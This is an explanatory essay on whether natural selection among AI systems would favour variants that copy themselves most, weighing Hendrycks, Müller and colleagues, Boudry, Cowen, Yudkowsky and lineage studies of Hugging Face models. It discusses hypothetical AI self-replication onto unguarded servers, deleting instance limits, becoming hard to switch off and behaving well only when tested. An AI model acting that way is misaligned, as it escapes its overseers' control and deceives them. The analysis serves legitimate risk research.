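# Whether Darwinian selection among AI systems would favor variants that copy themselves most

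## What the claim says and what natural selection requires

Darwinian selection among AI systems is a proposed process in which the competing variants that leave the most copies become the most common, as a fast-dividing strain of bacteria comes to outnumber a slow one in the same flask. The claim is that this happens whatever the variants' intelligence or goals. A *variant* is a version of an AI system that differs from others in its instructions, tools, code or *weights*. Weights are the learned numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, and a computer can copy them exactly as a file.

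The claim is that intelligence affects a variant's numbers only through its effect on copying. Intelligence can help a variant spread, for example when customers pay for the cleverer model, but a mediocre model that ships with every new phone will outnumber a brilliant one that nobody copies. Intentions also matter only through their effect on copying, so a variant can spread without any goal of spreading. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) likewise holds that selfish behavior, in the biologist's sense of behavior that spreads one's own information at the expense of others, requires no selfish intent.

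Samuel Butler published an early form of the idea in 1863 in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand. He proposed that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He also observed that machines still depended on people to reproduce them.

The present dispute is about that dependence. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish a *breeder scenario*, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from an *ecosystem scenario*, in which AI systems reproduce without human control and the environment does the selecting. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, who thinks the danger is smaller than they do, makes the same distinction in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) and calls the two outcomes domestication and going feral. Both scenarios involve selection, and Godfrey-Smith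 (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, sees no theoretical importance for biology in the distinction between natural and artificial selection. The scenarios differ in their *selection regime*, the conditions that determine which variants multiply, persist or disappear.

### Lewontin's conditions

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions: individuals in a population differ (variation), the different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that a population will evolve while all three hold.

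Variation among AI systems is easy to find but also easy to overestimate. Two companies' chatbots differ, and so do two copies of one chatbot running under different instructions. But selection cannot act among a million identical copies of a single model, however quickly they multiply. New differences arise through *mutation*, a change that occurs in copying and that later copies keep. Unlike some summaries of Darwinism, Godfrey-Smith does not require mutation to be random. A population can evolve on variation that somebody has steered, even toward improvement, though selection then explains less of the result. An engineer's deliberate edit to a model therefore counts. HUN-REN, a Hungarian research network, goes further in its account of Müller and colleagues' paper and expects evolvable AI to inherit acquired traits and to improve by design rather than by chance.

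Heredity requires less than exact copying. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and included cultural transmission as well as genes. Godfrey-Smith requires only that parents and offspring resemble each other more than randomly chosen members of different generations do. A model that a company retrained from an older one could meet this condition even if every weight had changed. *Copy fidelity*, the share of copies identical to the parent, may therefore be low even when there is plenty of *heritable variation*, the differences between variants that their copies tend to inherit.

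Some theorists start instead from the *replicator*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, Richard Dawkins defines a replicator broadly as anything in the universe of which copies are made, and then distinguishes a narrower class of active replicators, which influence their own chances of being copied further. The narrower class is the useful one here. It includes a weights file whose behavior leads people to download it more, but not a log file that a backup program duplicates every night. *Self-replication* is stricter still, and means that a system produces a working copy of itself by its own actions, given an environment that runs it. Selection does not require this, because people can do the copying, as they do when they download the weights file.

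Differential reproduction does not require competition for scarce resources. Lewontin's example is two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use. If one divides faster, its share rises, although neither takes food from the other. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which every individual splits into two, but some take one day and others take two. All leave the same number of offspring, but the fast type doubles daily while the slow type grows by a factor of about 1.41 per day. After ten days, a fast founder has 1,024 descendants and a slow founder has 32. Several textbook versions of the conditions for natural selection, including a later one of Lewontin's, count offspring per parent and so miss this case. AI systems are not all copied at the same intervals, so "the most copies" has to mean the most per unit of time.

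Meeting each condition separately does not guarantee change, a point the encyclopedia's entry on natural selection attributes to the philosopher Samir Okasha. As an invented example, suppose that talkative models leave more offspring than average and tend to have talkative offspring. Customers might still retrain the copies of the most-copied talkative models to be terse, while the offspring that stay talkative all come from models that are rarely copied. Talkativeness then need not spread. An observer has to check whether the parents that leave many copies are also the ones whose copies resemble them. The Price equation, a general formula for change in a trait's average, accounts for both the number of copies and their resemblance to the parent.

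### Three copies against two

Suppose a population starts with one each of two variants, C and D. In every round, each C makes three working copies and each D makes two, and then the parents shut down.

| Round | Copies of C | Copies of D | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 77.1% |
| 5 | 243 | 32 | 88.4% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 1,024 | 98.3% |

After ten rounds, C makes up 59,049 of the 60,073 copies. This result depends only on the number of Cs per D growing by half in each round, so C might be a better or worse assistant than D.

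Now suppose that C makes a third copy only because of a temporary setting that isn't copied with the file, so each of its copies makes two, as D does. In the first round C still leaves three copies and D leaves two. After that, the number of copies descended from each doubles every round. After ten rounds, C's *lineage*, the line of descent from one ancestor through successive copies, numbers 1,536, and D's numbers 1,024. C's lineage makes up 60% of the total, the same share as after the first round, because none of its copies inherited the tendency to make three.

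Biologists revised Lewontin's wording because of cases like the leftover 60%. His 1970 version requires that fitness itself pass from parent to offspring. Godfrey-Smith's counterexample is a population in which tall individuals have more offspring than short ones for only one generation. If height is heritable, the next generation is taller, even though the reproductive advantage has vanished. In the same way, any fixed mark that C's copies do inherit, such as a line in the file's header, rises to 60% after a single round in which C copies itself more than the others. But C's habit keeps spreading only if the copies inherit it.

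### Copies made and fitness

The word "working" matters in this example because *fitness* is the expected number of descendants that can themselves reproduce, which may be far below the number of copies made. In *The Two Faces of Fitness*, Sober (2001) calculates an organism's fitness by multiplying its probability of surviving from egg to adulthood by the number of offspring an adult can expect, so a trait that makes an organism hardier but sterile has a fitness of zero.

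Suppose a variant E makes ten copies a round, but nine of them crash on starting or lack the permissions to copy themselves. E makes five times as many copies as D but has half its fitness. After ten rounds, one E has left one descendant that can copy itself, while one D has left 1,024. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* gives the similar example of a bird that hatches so many chicks that the food, divided equally, keeps none of them alive. The short-lived helper agents that some AI systems start for single tasks are a limiting case. A system can start thousands in a day, but if none can start another or pass anything on, they resemble skin cells, whose lines of descent end when the body dies.

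The average number of copies per round can also mislead. A variant that leaves one copy in odd rounds and three in even rounds averages two, the same as D, but after ten rounds it has 243 descendants to D's 1,024. Growth multiplies, so each round with few copies leaves fewer descendants to copy in all later rounds. When fluctuations affect a whole generation at once, as they do here, Sober recommends the geometric mean, which is about 1.73 for this variant and 2 for D.

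Fitness also depends on the time span considered. Sober describes a trait that outbreeds its rival at first but later dies out, and sees no paradox in calling it fitter in the short term and less fit in the long term. The same would be true of an AI variant that copied itself so conspicuously that administrators purged it.

### Whether the claim is a tautology

Darwinism has long been criticized as true by definition, and the criticism applies here with some force. If "the fittest" just means "those that leave the most offspring", then "the fittest leave the most offspring" is empty, and "the best spreaders spread" seems no better. According to the encyclopedia's entry on fitness, biologists have invited the criticism by defining fitness in exactly this way. Philosophers usually reply that fitness is a disposition, like fragility. A fragile glass may never break, and a variant that is very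 likely to spread may leave no copies because the one server running it burned down. Since a variant's tendency to spread can differ from how much it actually spreads, a statement connecting the two is not true by definition.

How far this reply succeeds is still disputed, because nobody has found an easy general definition of the disposition. Sober allows that the principle may be a necessary truth and still explain things. The dispute matters little for judging AI systems. The arithmetic of C and D is empty in the sense that three to the tenth power exceeds two to the tenth power whatever happens in the world. The empirical questions are whether C really leaves three working copies, what about C produces the third, whether the copies keep that feature, and how many rounds pass before limits on hardware or money, or a person deleting the copies, end the growth. The answer to any of these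 could go against C.

Past success alone is therefore weak evidence of a variant's fitness. The same entry describes two hypothetical populations whose earlier counts suggest a reproductive ratio of 7 to 3, but whose next generation comes out 5 to 5. Chance may have affected the latest generation, or the earlier 7 to 3 may itself have been luck. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what about the variants makes one spread faster, which neither more counts of the same kind nor a month at the top of a download chart would show.

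### Gaining share, displacing rivals, harming people

People who say that selection favors prolific AI systems may mean that these systems become a larger share of all AI systems, that they displace the others, or that they harm people. Each claim requires different evidence.

If C's advantage is real, heritable and lasting, C will gain share, as the worked example shows, but it will not necessarily displace D. Although D ended with only 2% of the copies, it grew from one copy to 1,024, so C's success would not have harmed anyone who relied on D. Lewontin's bacteria in surplus broth can likewise all keep growing. C drives D out only if the two share a limit on their numbers. If there is room for only 1,000 copies in all, and deletions fall on both variants in proportion to their numbers, there are about 983 Cs and 17 Ds after ten rounds. After twenty rounds, the calculation gives a third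 of a copy of D, which in practice means none.

Even a hard limit may not be enough for C to eliminate D. The encyclopedia's account of natural selection describes populations in which each type spreads when rare, so the mixture settles at an intermediate point. AI variants could behave like this if, for example, security teams always targeted the most common variant. C would then lose its advantage as it became more common, and D would survive.

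Showing that a variant is harmful requires separate evidence about how it obtains its copies. Hendrycks argues that competition will tend to reward harmful traits. Boudry (2026), in *What Does AI Want?*, cautions against quickly inferring catastrophe from spread, since parasites almost never kill off their host populations and viruses often become less lethal over time. These precedents are only partly reassuring, because a virus can kill a great many people without wiping out the species. Boudry acknowledges this and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild. Still, the precedents show that the rate of copying and the rate of damage are separate quantities. The table would be the same whether C got its third copy from satisfied customers installing it again or by breaking into other people's servers.

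## The argument that competition among AI systems rewards spreading

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, made the best-known case for the claim. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. If both are true, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may well build unselfish systems, but Hendrycks expects other developers' selfish systems to outcompete them.

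Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly enough to include an AI that automates a task and puts people out of work, or one that helps engineers build models whose workings are harder to interpret. The term also covers an AI that makes sacrifices for other AIs but not for humans, because similar AIs carry much of the same information. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is selfish in this sense, since it saves relatives that share its genes. Hendrycks acknowledges that selfishness need not involve self-preservation or seeking power, so a variant's success at spreading does not show that it would resist shutdown.

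### Why AI systems would vary, persist and spread unequally

The first premise rests on Lewontin's three conditions. Hendrycks expects variation because an army, a corporation and a person who needs an assistant will want different models. Groups of different models also tend to make fewer errors than a single model, and are less likely to fail all at once. Several companies already sell competing models, so Hendrycks seems to be right about variation. The contrary assumption is that one AI will go from incompetent to nearly omnipotent almost overnight, before selection has any others to act on.

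Hendrycks calls heredity *retention* and defines it as any similarity between one generation of AI and the next, whether it comes from copying, editing or imitation. Even a model trained from scratch qualifies, because engineers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments. This definition may be too loose to support the conclusion, because two successive models could share an architecture and most of their training data but differ in whether they flatter users.

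An appendix to the paper gives a stricter version of the conditions, adapted from Godfrey-Smith. It applies them to one particular trait and requires that trait to be part of the reason some individuals leave more information behind. For selfishness to spread, selfishness itself must therefore meet the conditions, and a general resemblance between this year's models and last year's is not enough.

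Hendrycks's account of differential reproduction measures a system's fitness by how far it propagates, which includes people installing it and rivals imitating it. His example is web browsers. Chrome gained users by adding features they liked, while Internet Explorer became slow and incompatible with many sites, and Microsoft issued its last version in 2022. Microsoft's replacement, Edge, runs on the same technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design now spreads even through a competitor. But these browsers spread because users downloaded them and engineers borrowed from them, not because they did anything to copy themselves.

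### Firms and armies as selectors

In Hendrycks's account, selection among AI agents comes mostly from competition between companies. Companies give their agents goals and limits on how to pursue them. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has, plus illegal ones, so it does better whenever breaking the law is profitable and goes unnoticed. Its owner prospers, and others adopt similar agents. Supervision erodes in the same way, because managers who go months without correcting an agent stop paying people to check it.

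States face a harsher version of this competitive pressure. Hendrycks imagines leaders who see a 10% chance of losing control of autonomous weapons but would certainly lose a war if they held back and the enemy did not. They might reasonably take the risk, even though the worst outcome is human extinction.

The reasoning about extra options works only if those options have no drawbacks. An agent that sometimes breaks the law exposes its owner to fines and lost contracts, and an agent that deceives outsiders may deceive its owner too. Whether selection favors looser constraints depends on how often people catch the agent and how they respond.

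Hendrycks also appeals to history. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Two decades later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and large language models went on to acquire abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. At each step developers gave up some ability to see how the system worked in return for better performance. This is good evidence that competition can erode a safety property, but much weaker evidence that the newer systems are more selfish. Boudry cites the opposite trend, described by Will Rinehart, in which companies racing to release models have also had strong reasons to build better alignment tools, and their models score better on alignment tests.

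Both trends could be real. Hendrycks would answer that a test rewards passing the test, as when Volkswagen installed software that lowered its cars' emissions only during inspections. Models might likewise behave well only when tested, so good test scores do not settle the matter, though this does not show that the models are cheating.

### Why selfish traits would gain

If a company runs two AI systems and has to cut back, it will probably remove the one that is easy to remove and keep the one built into its daily operations. Hendrycks concludes that selection favors systems that are hard to switch off. A system that only appears useful can also spread as easily as one that is useful, if users cannot tell the difference. For example, people who reward a model for answers they believe are true will sometimes reward it for repeating their mistakes.

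Hendrycks also considers whether the mechanisms that produce cooperation in nature would protect people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and people may have little to offer far more capable AIs. Kin selection favors helping a relative when relatedness exceeds the ratio of the helper's loss to the recipient's gain. Hendrycks states this inequality backwards, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. AIs are much more closely related to each other than to people, so kin selection would make them favor each other. Group selection would have a similar effect, since a group of AIs might do better without human members.

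These arguments mostly concern AIs that no longer need people. While people do the copying, the number of copies of an AI depends almost completely on them, and the obvious way for it to spread is to please them. Hendrycks suggests deliberately tying AI propagation to people, as an artificial safeguard that selection might eventually overcome. Something like this arrangement already exists for commercial models when the company decides how many copies to run, but it is unclear how long it will last.

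### Copying as such and adoption by people

Most of the argument is therefore about adoption, since usefulness, flattery and entanglement all spread a system by influencing people's decisions to install or keep it. Self-copying comes up at only a few points. Hendrycks lists the ability to copy itself onto other computers among the harmful features that might give an AI an edge. He also predicts *fitness convergence*. If some AIs can edit their own values, a few may come to value their own propagation directly. Hendrycks expects these to outcompete AIs that also care about other things, until propagation is the only goal left among the successful ones.

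Hendrycks does not think it is useful to distinguish between artificial and natural selection. He argues that managers who must match their competitors have little choice but to pick the more competitive AI, so nearly all industrial AI development already proceeds by natural selection. He cites Godfrey-Smith in support, but Godfrey-Smith's point establishes only that both processes are selection. It does not settle which traits each one favors, and these can differ greatly, as they have for a farmer's wheat and the weeds in the same field.

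### The case from evolutionary biology

Müller and colleagues give a similar warning from a weaker premise. They define *evolvable AI* as AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution, and they think it may soon emerge from current trends. Boudry points out that, unlike Hendrycks, they do not claim that AI systems are already evolving in this way.

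The argument starts from evolution's tendency to produce selfish actors, with examples from both organisms and digital experiments. A variant that can use another's resources or copying machinery doesn't have to supply its own, so it can leave more copies, even though nobody designed it to cheat. This doesn't require great intelligence. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which evolved to manipulate and exploit its mammalian hosts. The virus has five genes and no nervous system, yet it can make a dog aggressive and fill its saliva with virus, so that a bite infects the next animal.

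Rabies shows that a replicator can exploit a far more intelligent creature, which refutes the idea that AI becomes dangerous only when it surpasses human intelligence. But it does not show that a simple program could do the same soon. The virus descends from a very long line of successful parasites, and its hosts' cells supply most of the machinery for copying it. An AI system also needs computers that will run it and a way to reach them. Müller and colleagues do not deny this. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they propose that the milestone to watch may be the level of complexity at which AI can evolve to become more complex, which they consider less arbitrary than human-level intelligence. Intelligence may still greatly help an AI get copies of itself to run.

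AI systems and people draw on the same resources, so an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert some that people need to survive, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Unlimited doubling would lead to this result. If a single copy draws one kilowatt and the number of copies doubles every week, they will need about 4.3 billion kilowatts after 32 weeks, more than the world's power stations produce on average. But the copies would run out of suitable computers long before then. The conclusion depends on whether the system could keep finding or building more computers, and on how soon people began deleting it.

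Müller and colleagues also expect AI evolution to be faster than biological evolution, because AI can inherit acquired and designed changes. If a company trains a model further and saves the new weights, every later copy has any skills it gained. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks, in an article in Stuff, compares this to bacteria picking up ready-made genes from one another. A language model might identify what it needs to replicate and survive, then find and add the code without waiting for a lucky mutation.

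Hendrycks imagines AIs modifying themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and millions or billions of AI generations within a human lifetime. But selection can act only as fast as differences in success appear. If customers decide once a month whether to keep a model, their choices can select among models only twelve times a year, however quickly engineers can edit the weights. A program that installs itself on unguarded machines could succeed or fail within seconds. The speed argument is therefore much stronger for AI systems that reproduce without people than for products on a market.

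In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich argue that even a ruthlessly competitive market need not favor selfish traits if intelligent planning guides development. But they accept that superintelligent AIs reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger.

### From useful to self-copying

The weakest step in the general argument is from "people reuse this system because it is useful" to "selection favors systems that copy themselves". Suppose accounting firms keep reusing a model because it prepares tax returns accurately. Selection then favors accuracy, and many generations of it might produce only better tax software. It does not favor any tendency in the model to copy itself, because the firms make all the copies and would make just as many without that tendency.

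Self-copying could even be a handicap. Suppose customers make two copies of each tax model per round, and one variant also tries to install itself elsewhere. If owners delete 5% of all that variant's copies, it needs slightly more than one successful extra installation for every ten models copied to keep pace with a variant that doesn't copy itself. With fewer, selection works against self-copying.

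Selection for useful work can still increase the capacity for self-copying as a by-product, without favoring any tendency to self-copy. Customers want agents that can write code, set up servers and recover from errors, and an agent needs much the same skills to install a working copy of itself. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) seem to take roughly this position in *Reply to Boudry*. They cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves, and say that this ability is not yet a consequence of evolution but would allow a transition to uncontrolled evolution. Selection for self-copying would begin only once such copies made further copies and passed on differences in how well they copied themselves.

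People can also spread a trait that is bad for them without the trait's carriers copying themselves. Müller and colleagues point out that a company may select for docility while the platforms that use its model select for engagement or for the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, by people with bad or careless aims, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. That describes the mechanism fairly, but the comparison is hardly reassuring, because cigarettes spread across the world and killed enormous numbers of people without copying themselves.

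Boudry goes further in *What Does AI Want?*, arguing that how well a deployed model deceives people has no effect on its future propagation. This seems too strong. If a model convinces users that poor work is good, they may renew their subscriptions, and its developer may train the next model on their approving ratings. Boudry is right that the developer still has to make the next model, and this feedback is slower and easier to interrupt than a virus's. But it exists wherever people choose models by appearances. Müller and colleagues argue that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their outward behavior, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but adds that dog breeders worked the same way for millennia without knowing any genetics.

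### Cowen's request for a model

Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen objected in *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that Hendrycks had offered a string of verbal arguments instead of a formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics have many models. Hendrycks was then putting the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen asked how secure a model should be before anyone announces such a number.

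Cowen argued that any such model should include two assumptions. The first is that people will, at least early on, reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, as they did when they preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The second is that people can use principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to its results when nobody can watch all of its work. If AIs are indifferent to risk, such contracts might get the best possible work out of them. If AIs dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat, and people may stop investing in AIs that shirk altogether, which is also a kind of selection.

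The first assumption is less of a problem for Hendrycks's argument than Cowen implies, since Hendrycks also lists usefulness among the traits that spread. They disagree about how far an AI can please people without serving them. Contracts help only if the AI responds to the reward and people can verify the results, and Hendrycks doubts that people can. Cowen's complaint still had force, because a model has to specify who makes the copies and what they can observe, while Hendrycks, arguing in words, shifts between different answers. Cowen was also right to be unimpressed by two of the anecdotes. In one, a Parisian dog pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them, and in the other, people in Delhi bred cobras for a bounty. Cowen says the second is probably false, and neither shows how often incentives go wrong.

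Models of selection among AI systems include Ely and Szentes's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). Their results depend on their assumptions about the selectors.

### Which premises are empirical

Hendrycks writes that natural selection is assured once basic conditions hold, leaving only its intensity in question. On this account, intensity increases with the speed of adaptation, the number of variants and the strength of competition. But strong selection can act against a trait as well as for it. A market may select strongly for accuracy while having no effect on self-copying, or while selecting against it. It follows from arithmetic that a heritable trait that keeps causing more working descendants will gain share. That is the core of the argument, but the other premises are claims about particular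 AI systems and their surroundings, and each could turn out false.

| Empirical premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Copies inherit the trait | Retraining or new instructions routinely remove it |
| The trait increases the number of working descendants | Its costs, including deletions by owners, exceed its gains |
| Competition leaves buyers no real choice | Firms that refuse selfish systems keep their customers |
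| Unauthorized copies can make further copies | They fail to run, or their lineages soon end |
| Selection outpaces human responses | Owners find and delete variants within a few generations |
| Growth continues until people lose vital resources | Shortages of hardware or money stop it much earlier |

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for such measurements. They find the distinction between human-controlled breeding and open ecosystems useful, but think regulators cannot act on it without a reproducible way to tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls. They would examine both the model's abilities and the whole system around it.

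Müller and colleagues would ban the release of self-replicating agents without waiting for the measurements. In their reply to Boudry, they invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective protection against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry also supports a ban, but objects that the principle tends to ignore the benefits people forgo, and blames it for needless deaths caused by opposition to nuclear power. A ban can be sensible even when the argument's premises are uncertain, so support for a ban is not evidence that the premises are true.

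## Checking whether AI copies inherit differences

Variants that copy themselves most can take over a population only if their copies inherit whatever made them copy more. One objection to the claim that selection would favor these variants is that copies of an AI model are identical, so they have no differences to inherit.

### Why exact copies cannot evolve

Copying a weights file, like copying any other file, reproduces every number in the original, and a checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, will reveal almost any error. Suppose a thousand customers receive the same model, and some make fifty more copies while others make none. This difference comes entirely from the customers, because the models are identical. The next generation would have the same weights whichever customers did the copying, so selection has changed nothing.

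Yudkowsky's *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007) made this argument about self-copying molecular machines. It starts from the simplest form of the Price equation, in which the change in a trait's average equals the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. Covariance depends on how much individuals vary as well as on how closely the trait correlates with reproduction, so even a perfect correlation can produce almost no change if individuals vary little. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a heritable error cuts this to 999.99999 seconds. If both lines could double forever, the faster one would need about 3,200 years to double its numbers relative to the slower one, but both would run out of matter long before that.

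Engineers can also suppress variation on purpose. Yudkowsky cites a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, to encrypt the instructions for building a machine so that one wrong bit scrambles all of them. AI developers can get similar protection by refusing to run any file whose checksum or digital signature is wrong.

Random errors that slipped through would rarely help a variant spread. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a book on artificial replicators, points out that organisms evolved through small mutations, while designers develop working machines through steps unlike random damage. Random errors in such a machine are therefore unlikely to produce another working design, let alone a better one. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), every copying error in a minimal self-copying model was lethal, though in a longer version one mutant passed a harmless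 error to all 20 of its children.

If this argument is right, only competition between different models remains, and that may not produce much evolution. Yudkowsky gives the example of corporations, which compete and go bankrupt but whose spin-offs barely resemble them. Bankruptcy removes some bad companies without making the next generation much better, just as the early death of short-lived stars does not make future stars last longer. Yudkowsky argues that selection can build complex adaptations only if traits and reproduction both vary substantially, the two stay correlated, and traits are inherited faithfully through many generations with frequent births.

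A dangerous change might not have to meet that high standard. A reader of the essay replied with an example of tiny robots that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A single mutation that disabled the circuit could start exponential growth without any new complex machinery. For an AI agent, the equivalent of the circuit might be one line in a settings file that limits it to ten running instances. If somebody deletes the line, exact copying ensures that every descendant lacks the limit too.

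The objection is therefore about the supply of new differences and gives no reason to doubt heredity, since faithful copying preserves a difference once it exists. Metzger (2004), in an email to Yudkowsky, *Re: Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, argued that any change creates several classes of competing entities. That is true, but Yudkowsky's example of the machine with its hundred-thousandth of a second shows that some of these classes will compete too weakly to matter.

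### What copies can inherit

The exact-copy argument is sound for a file that nobody alters. But people frequently alter weights files, and what multiplies is often a larger system that includes the file. Rana and Singh list prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies among the things one version of an agent can pass to the next.

**Fine-tuning** means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, which a person usually chooses. This training adjusts the parent model's weights, so the resulting child keeps much of what the parent learned. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, tested whether this inheritance is strong enough to reveal a model's ancestry. They built 25 family trees from three base models and seven tasks, then tried to reconstruct the trees from the probability each model assigned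 to the correct answers for each task, without looking at any weights. Fine-tuning on a task raises this probability, and later descendants keep much of the increase. A child should therefore show a gain over its parent on one task and over its grandparent on two.

Their main method identified the right parent 74% of the time when they used the original training examples, compared with about 17% for guessing in their seven-model trees. The researchers knew all the tasks and had every member of each family, so tracing real lineages would be harder. In *LLM DNA*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) summarized the behavior of each of 305 existing models as a short list of numbers. Comparing these lists revealed family relationships that nobody had documented.

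Fine-tuning can affect how often people copy a model, for example by making it better at a popular task. Fine-tuned models can also inherit weaknesses from their base model. Ogawa and colleagues cite evidence that attack prompts designed for a base model work better on models fine-tuned from it than prompts designed for unrelated models do. A weakness that nobody notices could spread widely this way, even if it doesn't help the models that have it.

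**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models, most simply by averaging them. People choose the parents, and a successful merge can bring together skills from separate lineages. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, compare it to sexual reproduction, though they found it much rarer than other ways of deriving a model. Plain averaging dilutes differences. If every model in a population were the average of two randomly chosen parents, the variance in each weight would halve each generation. Critics raised the same problem against Darwin, before biologists knew that genes are passed on intact. Merging methods that keep some of a parent's weights unchanged would avoid part of this loss.

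Adapters are small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior while leaving the original weights alone. The widely used LoRA method adds the product of two thin grids of numbers to a large grid of weights. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid holds about 16.8 million weights, while two thin grids of width 8 hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. This makes new variants easy to produce and share. But an adapter is useful only with a suitable base model, so its spread depends on the base model's. Laufer and colleagues also found that adapters are much less likely than fine-tuned models to have modified descendants. People might download an adapter a million times without anyone building on it, in which case selection can favor some existing adapters over others but cannot accumulate improvements.

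**Stored memory** consists of notes that an agent keeps between sessions. Suppose two agents have identical weights, but one has recorded which servers accept its password. If that agent starts a new instance, the instance inherits this knowledge only if it also receives the notes. The knowledge could then help it make more copies. Rana and Singh describe Continual Harness, in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills, memory and helper agents during one continuous run. These revisions become heritable when another agent starts from the revised state.

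**Instructions** are text that the model reads before it begins a task. A computer can copy them as exactly as it copies weights, and a person or an agent can change them in seconds. An instruction to start a helper whenever more than ten tasks are waiting would affect the number of copies more directly than most changes to the weights. But an agent that writes its successor's instructions in its own words may leave that instruction out, so the copy can be inexact even when the weights are identical.

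Agent code is the program that runs the model, gives it tools and handles its files. Programmers and some agents edit this code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system from 2025, coding agents rewrite their own code and the new versions inherit the edits. Since a routine for copying an agent is code, an edit could improve copying directly. Boudry notes that coding tests chosen by people largely decide which of these agents have offspring, so better copying would give them an advantage only if it also raised their scores.

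The exact-copy argument thus holds for a fleet of identical models that run under the same instructions and keep no memories. For a less uniform fleet, an observer needs to know what each new copy received. Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memory states, tools, adapters and merges as well as models. An observer could use these records to check, for instance, whether a thousand agents that share one weights file had begun to pass on different memories.

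### Family resemblance among two million models

The largest body of evidence on inheritance comes from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Laufer and colleagues collected records of 1.86 million models there and linked each derived model to the parent its developer had listed. One typical family descends from IBM's Granite 3.1. The base model had 18 children. Five were fine-tuned models, and the other 13 were quantizations, which are compressed copies that store the weights less precisely. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had children of their own, but the family still grew to 147 models over five generations.

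The researchers used each model's *metadata*, a short structured description that includes its license, task and languages, as a stand-in for DNA. They separately analyzed *model cards*, the longer documents in which developers describe their models. For both kinds of text, they measured similarity by counting the character edits needed to turn one model's text into another's, by comparing how often terms appeared, and by repeating that comparison with extra weight on rare terms. The main analysis covered only fine-tuned models, so that each had a single parent.

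By all these measures, models in the same family resembled each other more than randomly paired models did. Resemblance also declined with distance in the family tree. Parents and children were more alike than either grandparents and grandchildren or uncles and nephews.

But siblings resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation in an asexual species would produce the opposite pattern, because a child differs from its parent by one set of mutations and from its sibling by two. Laufer and colleagues conclude that mutation is fast and directed, with children of the same parent tending to change in the same ways.

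A few changes in a common direction would not make siblings match each other more often than they match their parent. Suppose each child has an independent 15% chance of replacing its parent's license with the same new one. Parent and child then match 85% of the time, but siblings match only 74.5% of the time. For siblings to match more often on a trait like this, more than half of a parent's children have to make the same change. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from record-keeping. Every fine-tuned model carries a tag naming its parent, so siblings share a tag that their parent lacks. Siblings' model cards may also look alike because software wrote them, since about 30% of derived models have cards labeled as automatically generated. The result also mostly describes very large families, because the study's totals imply that the average fine-tuned model has about 1,250 siblings.

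Licenses differed between parent and child models in 15% of about 320,000 cases, and tasks differed in 23%. By comparison, Yudkowsky puts DNA's error rate at about one in a hundred million per base per generation. Most of the changes also ran in consistent directions. The 20 most common licenses could be ordered so that 84% of the changes among them went the same way, generally from restrictive licenses to more open ones, even where this might break the parent model's terms. Descendants also tended to list fewer languages, usually keeping English, and their model cards were about half as long.

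These figures are mutation rates for the models' metadata, not their behavior. Changing a license does not alter a model's weights, and fine-tuning can change behavior greatly without changing the metadata. A license can still affect reproduction, because companies are more likely to build on a model they can legally sell. The data also include only relationships that developers reported.

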